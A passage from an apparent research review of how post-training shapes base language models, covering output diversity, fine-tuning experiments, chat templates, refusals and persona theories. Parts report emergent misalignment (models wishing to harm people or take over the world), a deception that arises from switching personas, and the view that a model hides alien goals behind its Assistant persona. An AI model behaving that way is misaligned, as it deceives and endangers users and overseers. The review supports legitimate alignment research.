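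Yang and colleagues then tried to narrow a base model's output without training it. They started its response with a few words in the style of a tuned model, such as "Sure", and the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that tuning steers a model towards openings like these, and that the predictable continuations already exist in the base model. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that "Okay" raises a base model's mathematics scores. However, a low branching factor shows only that the base model's output has become more predictable, and that output may still differ from the tuned model's.

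Switching between the two models can recover some of the lost variety. Yang's dissertation presents BACO, a system that selects either the base model or its tuned version to generate each token. BACO balanced variety and quality better than the alternatives tested, by the measures used.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

To see which stage of post-training reduces variety, researchers need checkpoints from every stage. Olmo 3 provides them for three lines of models that start from the same base model. Think models reason before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 responses to each prompt from 13 of the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks. They used embeddings to measure how much the responses differed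 in meaning, leaving out the reasoning that came before a Think model's answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety as 100%:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's fine-tuning increased variety. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which retained 38% of the base model's variety, and raised this to 62% before DPO lowered it again. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two other models wrote Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in content and format, and retraining a model that has already lost variety may itself affect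 the result.

RL-Zero's result conflicts with a simple reading of the theory of reward training. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so in the ideal case the model would eventually give all its probability to the highest-scoring responses. In practice, training stopped far short of that. The RL-Zero models also improved less, answering 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

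The models mainly lost variety in meaning. When writing stories, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 clearly different stories in 16 attempts, while the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. Over the same training, the variety of Think's wording more than tripled. Gude and colleagues found a narrower range of word types in tuned models, but they measured variety across articles on different subjects, not across repeated answers to one prompt. A model can use many different words for the same story and still rely on the same grammar from one article to the next. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

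Less variety can also mean fewer mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again using only the correct responses. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so most of what had disappeared was wrong answers. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On these tasks, the tuned models had also stopped producing many different but equally correct responses.

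Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's narrow range depends on its reasoning before it answers. They prefilled its response with an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and by 32% on geometry, but variety hardly changed on most tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changing the format can't undo it. However, the prompt still looked like a conversation with an assistant, which gave the model little evidence of a different kind of document. Asking for the same story in a plain document with no chat markers would be a stronger test.

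## Fine-tuning experiments: what training brings out

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers train a model on selected data and then test it on requests the data didn't cover. If a few examples, or examples of a single task, change how the model handles many other tasks, the model probably had most of that behaviour already. If the change requires a lot of data, the training may be adding something new.

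### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of the selection view, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

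"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses. The researchers took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had to sound like one helpful assistant, so the researchers left out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changed "This article" to "The following answer" at the start of wikiHow pages.

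Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The training data contained only single exchanges, but LIMA could still hold a longer conversation, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

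The model could also handle unfamiliar formats. The researchers rated 20 responses to prompts unlike any in the training data, such as a request for stand-up comedy, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures. In their main sample of 50 responses, they judged 50% excellent and 12% failures.

These results show that 1,000 examples can teach a strong base model to answer like an assistant. They are weaker evidence that further training would add nothing more, because the 43% includes ties and raters may prefer a pleasant style. The hypothesis also fits refusals less well. After training on 13 examples of declining harmful requests, LIMA responded safely to only six of ten malicious prompts.

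### Training without instructions, or on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained a model on only the responses from the LIMA data, so no training example paired a request for a recipe with a recipe. They compared this model with one trained on the complete examples, using another language model as judge. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

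Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with no fine-tuning and 43.3% after training on responses alone. An early Olmo model went from 4.7% to 43.7%. The Olmo result matters because the model's developers hadn't deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining mix.

The base models could apparently already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction, the base Llama model assigned the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Both responses can still be very improbable if the model assigns most of the probability to a different kind of text, such as another instruction. Training on responses makes assistant-like text more probable in general, and the model's existing ability to match responses to instructions can then affect what it writes.

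Even the right kind of response turned out to be unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on single tasks and tested them on general requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B win rate | Olmo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
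| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only to write poems explained it in prose. The training did leave small traces. The recipe model began its answer to the same question with a hyphen, as in a list of ingredients, and the mathematics model often ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, the format of its training solutions.

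The chess models were the exception and responded to almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways. Once a model has learned to start with "1. e4" whatever the prompt, that opening leads it to continue with a chess game, much as starting with "Okay" led Olmo to write a worked solution.

The researchers got a similar effect without training by adjusting the base Llama model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, the second penalised tokens that the response had already used, and the third raised or lowered 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The tokens it lowered included "<", which appears in the chat template, and "I" and "should", which the base model tended to start mistaken refusals with. The win rate rose to 24.4%. Without the rule about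 endings it was 10.4%, and removing either of the other rules lowered it by at least eight points.

So a base model is a poor assistant partly because it doesn't stop, repeats itself or copies the template's markers. But the rules and the single-task training got only about halfway to the win rate of training on real responses. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the rule-based answers, which they didn't pick for quality. All three are coherent, but only one answers the question well. The researchers say many of the answers they didn't print were more reasonable.

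### Reinforcement learning on known mixtures

Most studies of post-training start from a model whose pretraining data are secret or too large to search. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training mix contained mathematical documents and code, plus different amounts of three sets of solved problems:

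| Set | Problems | Form of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python functions |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | code, in a different layout |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary prose |

The solutions followed the questions with no chat markers. Because each set has its own tags and layout, the researchers could tell which set a response imitated. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

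A small model pretrained on all three sets at first used all three formats. Within one pass through the training questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style Python. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. But by the end of training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

Models didn't always settle on their most common or most accurate format during reinforcement learning. One model had been trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its responses followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but it soon switched to TinyGSM. A model trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 started with similar shares but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. It ended up worse at mathematics than the first model. The 1-billion-parameter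 model trained on all three datasets moved to prose, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate.

Such a complete switch goes beyond what conditioning on correct answers would produce. Suppose solutions in the 62% format are right 10% of the time and those in the 28% format 30% of the time (invented figures). Correct solutions in the two formats then make up 6.2% and 8.4% of all responses. Keeping only these would give a mix of about 42% and 58%, so neither format would disappear. In real training, a format that gains share in one round appears more often in the next round's samples and so receives more reward.

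With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the small model still preferred TinyGSM but kept some prose solutions. Its final accuracy was about the same, and the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts no longer fell.

Choosing a format doesn't account for all the improvement. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM also became more accurate, while its functions followed that dataset's conventions more and more closely. Among the larger models, one whose pretraining data had solved problems only from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6% on the competition problems in MATH-500, and one with all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. Reinforcement learning included no competition problems for either model. Zhao and colleagues found little or no gain in accuracy on problems from recent years of AIME, a harder competition.

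### Insecure code and old bird names

In *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning selected among ways of setting out a solution. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can also change what sort of person the model writes as. In the best known, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer simple programming tasks with insecure code. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is partial, since most of the Qwen model's answers in Nadaf's study showed no misalignment.

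Marks and colleagues discuss a less sinister case, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. When asked about the United States, it gave the number of states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s. A list of birds doesn't include the number of states, but a text that uses the old names is likely to be old, and an old text is likely to give the old number.

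Insecure code can likewise be evidence about its author, as in the "inference" account that Nadaf considers. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious, and malice affects much more than the code a person writes.

If this explanation is right, the same code should have a different effect when something else accounts for it. Researchers tested this with inoculation prompting, which keeps the insecure responses but changes the user's request to ask for insecure code. The code is then evidence only that the assistant does what people ask. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained on these examples doesn't become broadly misaligned. They compare this to how a child learns different things from being praised for bullying and from being praised for playing a bully in a school play.

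A simpler explanation is that the added request might work as a label, so that the model learns to write insecure code when the label is there and otherwise changes little. Zhang and colleagues saw this with their medical textbooks, where a random string protected the model's general expectations just as well as a descriptive sentence did. A random string before each programming task would therefore be a good control. The string gives no innocent reason for writing insecure code, so it should fail if inoculation depends on what the request implies about the assistant.

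Evidence from inside the network favours the idea that the model adopts a character. Researchers who examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment found several features that had become more active. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment, the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Fine-tuning apparently drew on something the model had learned from such quotations during pretraining.

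Training a model on descriptions of an assistant can have a similar effect to training it on examples of the assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

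### Answers that carry an identity

In 2026 researchers found that fine-tuning a model on an assistant's ordinary answers can also transfer the assistant's name. They collected several AI assistants' answers to about 1,000 everyday questions, removed any that mentioned a model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. As a control, they trained the same models on answers written by people. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

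The base version of Olmo 3 32B already claimed to be an AI assistant from one company or another in some of its answers. Fine-tuning changed which one:

| Fine-tuning data | Claims to be GPT | Claims to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human answers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 70.5% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answers | not given | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's answers | not given | 54.0% |

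Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on this model, probably because its pretraining data included many texts by and about well-known assistants, and the base model had learned from them how each assistant writes. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. The tuned models also tended to name an older, more famous assistant related to the one that had generated their training data.

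The effect was stronger in models with more recent pretraining data. Eight of the nine base models tested claimed to be GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The exception was Pythia, whose training data predate ChatGPT. Claude's answers had a clear effect only on the more recent models, and Gemini's only on some of the newest. Within the same family, larger models also showed a stronger effect, so the date isn't the only factor.

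Style seems to matter more than content. The researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English with no formatting ("Brazil have many cities"), then trained three models on the rewrites. All three were already post-trained and had shown large effects with the original answers. With the rewrites, the effect almost vanished in two of them and fell from 66 to 28 percentage points in the third, DeepSeek-V3.1. The experiment used one training run per condition and the same settings throughout, so small differences between models mean little.

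The new identity can be shallow. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers to the identity questions. But it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called the island's status "complex and contested".

### Character or document

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is one way to interpret these results. It predicts that training on a response to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. This is a special case of the view that fine-tuning is conditioning, in which the training examples are evidence about a single speaker, the Assistant.

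An inferred character explains the insecure-code results better than an inferred format does. The layout of a program doesn't suggest a wish to take over the world, and the inoculated examples contain the same programs but don't have the same effect. The model's inference about who wrote the code links the training data to the later behaviour.

The character reading explains much less about the results in *Echo Chamber*. The same mathematician could write a Python function or a paragraph of prose, so a model that switches from one to the other hasn't changed its personality. The reading also doesn't explain why a rule about when to stop made such a difference to Hewitt and colleagues' base model. In these cases, the training or the rules changed the kind of text the model produced.

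The bird-name result fits both readings, because a speaker from the 1880s and a book from the 1880s would both give 38 states. To tell the readings apart, researchers could ask the model to continue a news report that contains no assistant. The report should be current if training moved only the Assistant into the past, but out of date if training changed the model's estimate of when its documents were written.

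The Qwen model that called itself Claude is harder to explain with the character reading, because a complete character would presumably have included Claude's opinions. The model may instead have learned that text in this style tends to include a certain self-introduction. Or Qwen's earlier post-training may have fixed its answers about Taiwan too firmly for training on 1,000 everyday answers to change them.

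If a document's type includes its author and situation as well as its form, then character is part of document type, and asking "what kind of document is this?" explains more than asking "what kind of character is this?" But the document question is also vaguer, because almost any result of training on insecure code could fit it unless one specifies in advance which part of the document the training should change. The character question leads to a definite prediction.

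The persona selection model has some of the same vagueness. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out internally that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every mistake a person wouldn't make is treated as a failed portrayal, few observations could count against the theory.

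They also describe how training could produce behaviour that belongs to no single character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is dishonest. The deception comes from the rule for choosing between them, so someone who examined only the characters would miss it.

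### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The selection view is weakest where fine-tuning gives a model an ability it lacked. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and cite mixed evidence. In one study, language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reports that language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples.

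A rise in a test score can't by itself show whether training elicited an ability or taught it, since a model that can't do a task and one that merely doesn't do it both start at zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model absorbs from its training examples:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

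Here n is the number of examples, and loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's probabilities. The first term is the total number of bits needed to encode all the answers as the model learns. The second is the total for the same number of answers using the finished model, so the difference is the amount of information the model gained from training.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each model's loss starts at 1 bit per answer, the same as guessing, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the first model's loss drops after ten examples, its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits, which is 9 more than the 100 bits it would have had at 0.1 bits per answer throughout. If the second model's loss drops only after 500 examples, its total is 550 bits, and the difference is 450. The first model probably only had to learn what kind of answer was expected,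 while the second had much more to learn. But a very simple new rule could also be learned from few examples, so a small difference doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

*Bits That Count* reports that, by this measure, eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to recover much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred parameters can't store much mathematics or science, so most of the knowledge the model used must have been in the rest.

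The same data can bring out an ability in one model but not in another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse.

Chess puzzles seem to be at the other end of the scale. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a limited number of added weights. The smallest LoRA version tested solved 32.1% of puzzles, a larger one 38.8%, and full fine-tuning 40.9%. The researchers conclude that chess requires new knowledge. The steady rise fits that conclusion, but full fine-tuning beat the larger LoRA version by only about two points, and scores could also rise with the number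 of trained weights if training were bringing out abilities the model already had.

### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining text was all human games, written in a notation of 81 tokens, so the models had only one kind of document to learn. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right.

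In chess, researchers could list every legal move and compare its probability before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. The training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, more often as the puzzles got harder.

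The researchers also tested whether the training had simply exaggerated the model's existing preferences, which would mean that

probability after ∝ (probability before)^α

with the same α above 1 for every position. On average the preferences did become sharper, but the best value of α varied a lot from position to position and the formula fitted only moderately well.

This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing behavior, although a nearly absent move was still available to reinforce. A move with a 4% probability has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and the reward can then reinforce it. For most model sizes, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose with reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell slightly. Shen and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error after pretraining closely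 predicted how well it would play after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. The models still had trouble finding lines of more than five moves.

### Selecting and improving strategies

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated choosing a method from getting better at using it. Its experiments used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that a model couldn't rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model applied a series of steps to a known number. In inversion problems, it received the result and had to find the starting number.

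The model could reason forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small tuned Qwen model on forward solutions, on backward solutions, or on a random mixture, always with two to five steps per problem. They then applied reinforcement learning, either on similar problems or on harder ones with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on the harder problems:

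| Solutions in fine-tuning | Problem type | After fine-tuning | After RL on easy problems | After RL on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |

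The models that had only one method never became good at the problems that method didn't suit. The mixed model learned within about 40 training steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Unlike the models in *Echo Chamber*, it kept both methods, probably because each was clearly better for one type of problem and the model could identify the type from the question.

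Improvement took longer and required hard problems. The backward model's rise from 38.9% to 96.0% can't be due to choosing between methods, because it had only one. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model could already undo a single step, but it couldn't reliably undo nine in a row until after reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested problems in several parts, where each part required the answer to the one before. When the fine-tuning data included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that another group found the opposite on a different task, where reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

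## What post-training suppresses, and what remains outside the chat format

Post-training largely stops a model from continuing a request for a poem as if it were part of a worksheet or forum thread. It may have erased those continuations or only made them unlikely. Researchers can check which by prompting for them more strongly or retraining the model briefly. The suppression may also depend on the chat template, which researchers can test by removing the template's markers and seeing whether the continuations return.

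### Without the chat markers

Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" and no chat formatting. The model continued the text instead of writing a poem, closing a quotation mark and a series of brackets and then listing the settings of a Jupyter notebook (a file that mixes code and text), including the Python version. It apparently treated the request as a string stored in such a file. In the researchers' experience, tuned models usually write very similarly to base models outside a dialogue.

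Something similar can happen inside a dialogue. When a user's entire message was "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 continued with Python code for calling Anthropic's own models. Programmers use a name in braces to mark where a program should insert text, and programs that call Claude can contain the same turn labels as a real conversation. The labels fitted either kind of document, and the message made code more likely. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which an assistant, asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, eventually began producing text resembling its pretraining data.

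These are isolated outputs, but Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 tuned models without the chat template. Each text began with one of 36 openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually," or "This article presents,". The continuations covered more than a hundred subjects and varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Llama models tended towards literature. With the template, models given an opening such as "Let's think step by step." often asked what the user would like to think through.

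Kwon and Zou studied only tuned models, so their results don't show which of these habits come from pretraining. Removing the template doesn't necessarily make a tuned model behave like its base model. In one text, GPT-OSS works through a half-remembered contest problem and drafts an "Implementation plan", much like the reasoning that a tuned model writes before it answers.

G. and Lindsey found one effect of tuning that does seem to depend on the chat format. They added a single token to a context and measured how Llama 3.1 70B's uncertainty about the following token changed. Surprising tokens raised uncertainty by similar amounts in the base and tuned versions. But in the chat format, the tuned model's uncertainty fell after tokens that were exactly as surprising as it had expected. On web text without the chat template, its uncertainty hardly changed after such tokens, as in the base model.

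### Effects that depend partly on the template

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effect of the template from that of the weights. He asked eight pairs of base and tuned models, with up to 9 billion parameters, ten questions that invite a model to talk about itself, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" The table shows how often the answers contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or a claim of experience ("I feel", "I wonder"):

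| Answers with | Base model | Tuned model, no template | Tuned model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers, 24 points appeared without the template and so came from the weights. Post-training suppressed claims of experience only in the chat format. Without the template, the tuned models made these claims almost three times as often as the base models did, perhaps because they talked about themselves more in general. With the template, they made almost none.

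Maczan also found a direction in the activations of three tuned models that separated answers with disclaimers from those without. When the models wrote without the template, adding this direction restored disclaimers to at least their rate with the template. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template. The evidence is weaker for the Qwen model, because adding a random direction of the same size also changed its disclaimer rate, lowering it by 25 percentage points.

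The template matters much less for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to views that other people suggest. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested base and tuned models in plain text and in chat format, and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. Post-training made models firmer in both formats. Firmness, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), was 5.0 in plain text and 5.9 in chat for a tuned model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 3.5 and 2.1 for a base model with 70 billion.

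The format did affect whom the base model Olmo 2 deferred to. In plain text, it gave more weight to a user's suggestion than to a professor's, but when the researchers labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", it gave more weight to the professor's.

### Refusals before and after post-training

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and their tuned versions on 100 harmful requests formatted as dialogues. The base models refused 48% on average and the tuned models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The study counted only responses that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some refusals, especially by base models.

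ChatGPT answers in the pretraining data might explain some of the base models' refusals, but not those of LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three, which refused about half the requests despite learning from web pages collected before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its tuned version gave long, moralising explanations.

In a later check, Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers. When the prompt began by describing an assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it couldn't understand or do the task. The description doesn't mention refusing, so the model seems to have inferred that this kind of character would refuse. An excuse may also have been easier to generate than an answer.

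In the two newer models, Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. Removing a single direction from the base models' activations almost stopped them from refusing, and a direction taken from the tuned versions made the base models refuse more. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction had little effect on refusals, so post-training may have added something different there. The comparison is uncertain because LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model and Gemma's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data.

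The effects of safety training can be concentrated in the first words of a response, but they can also extend to text that isn't a response. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a non-dialogue document titled as instructions for making a biological weapon. The model changed the subject every time. The researchers report that tuned models strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content in any format. Gaps in the pretraining data might explain a vague continuation, but they less easily explain a change of subject.

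### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues also looked for the Assistant's preferences in text attributed to someone else. In one text, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water. The user flips the coin, and the text stops after "it came up".

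The next word is the user's, and nothing in the text favours heads or tails. But the tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then made 50 versions from five tasks the model likes and five it dislikes, and heads led to the liked task in half of them. The tuned model consistently favoured whichever outcome led to the liked task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

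Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on 13 pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The test used 400 texts and varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out. The base models gave the harmless outcome a probability near 50%, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Among the tuned models, the probability was 54% in Llama 3.1 8B, 79% in Gemma 3 27B and 83% in Qwen2.5 14B. Larger models generally had a stronger bias, though Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful outcome. The bias also appeared without the chat template.

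In checkpoints of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply after DPO. It never appeared in the Think model, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's preference data consist of ranked chat responses from an assistant, while the Think model's consist of pairs of strong and weak reasoning. This suggests that the bias comes from rewarding a certain kind of conduct rather than from DPO itself.

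The bias is hard to explain as something post-training taught the models about users, because safety training contains many harmful requests and should lead the models to expect more of them. Nguyen also tested models with emergent misalignment, whose extra training paired ordinary requests with bad medical, sporting or financial advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sporting advice lowered the harmless outcome from 54% to 43%, the financial advice lowered it to about 42%, and the medical advice removed the bias. In the Qwen models, the bias shrank but didn't reverse. The users in that training data had asked for nothing harmful, so the change probably came from the assistant's side of the dialogue.

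The harmful tasks that a model most clearly rejected when asked for its own preference also tended to produce the largest bias in the coin flip (a correlation of 0.62 across six models). However, every pair in Nguyen's test contained one harmless task and one harmful task, so a model that merely steers away from harmful text could produce the same pattern. Pairs of harmless tasks, one of which the model prefers, would better test whether its preferences in general affect what it expects the user to write.

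### What a tuned model might be

Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on where a tuned model's goals, if it has any, come from. On one view, the model is still a pure predictor. It works like a neutral engine running a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. This would follow if fine-tuning were only conditioning. A looser version allows for filters that keep certain content out of the engine's output.

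On the router view, post-training builds a mechanism for choosing which persona to show, and the choices can serve a goal that no persona has. For example, a model trained to hold people's attention might try out personas until one keeps the user talking. A more extreme view is that the model is an agent with alien goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask. Researchers call this the "shoggoth" view, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

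The cat poem counts against a strong form of the shoggoth view. An agent with its own goals would presumably pursue them outside the chat format too, but Marks and colleagues usually see no more sign of coherent goals there than in base models. The agent could be hiding its goals, but then no ordinary output would count against the view.

The coin flip is hard to reconcile with a pure predictor, because training on an assistant's answers gives no evidence about how coins land. A filter explains the weapon document well but the coin flip less well. The word "tails" is harmless in itself, so the filter would have to depend on the request that "tails" leads to. Even then, weakening the filter should return the probabilities to 50%, but the bad advice pushed them past 50% in Llama 3.1 8B. That reversal was fairly small and appeared in only one of the models, so it is suggestive at most.

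Defenders of the predictor view can appeal to "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, including other speakers' words. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write stories in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the preference may have become part of the predictor itself, so that the predictor underneath the character is no longer neutral. Nguyen's results don't distinguish leakage from this last possibility. He proposes training models to play other characters and checking whether the bias follows each character's preferences. Another useful test would be a news report about two strangers and a coin, with no assistant in it.

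None of these observations requires a router. Persona drift isn't evidence for one either, because a predictor would also adjust a character to fit the context. Evidence for a router would have to show that the changes serve a goal the characters lack.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a source of preferences that a model's personas share. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict from its activations how much it favoured each task. Steering along the probe's direction could shift how often the model chose a given task from about 1% to 99%. They then told the model to play other characters, including an evil one.

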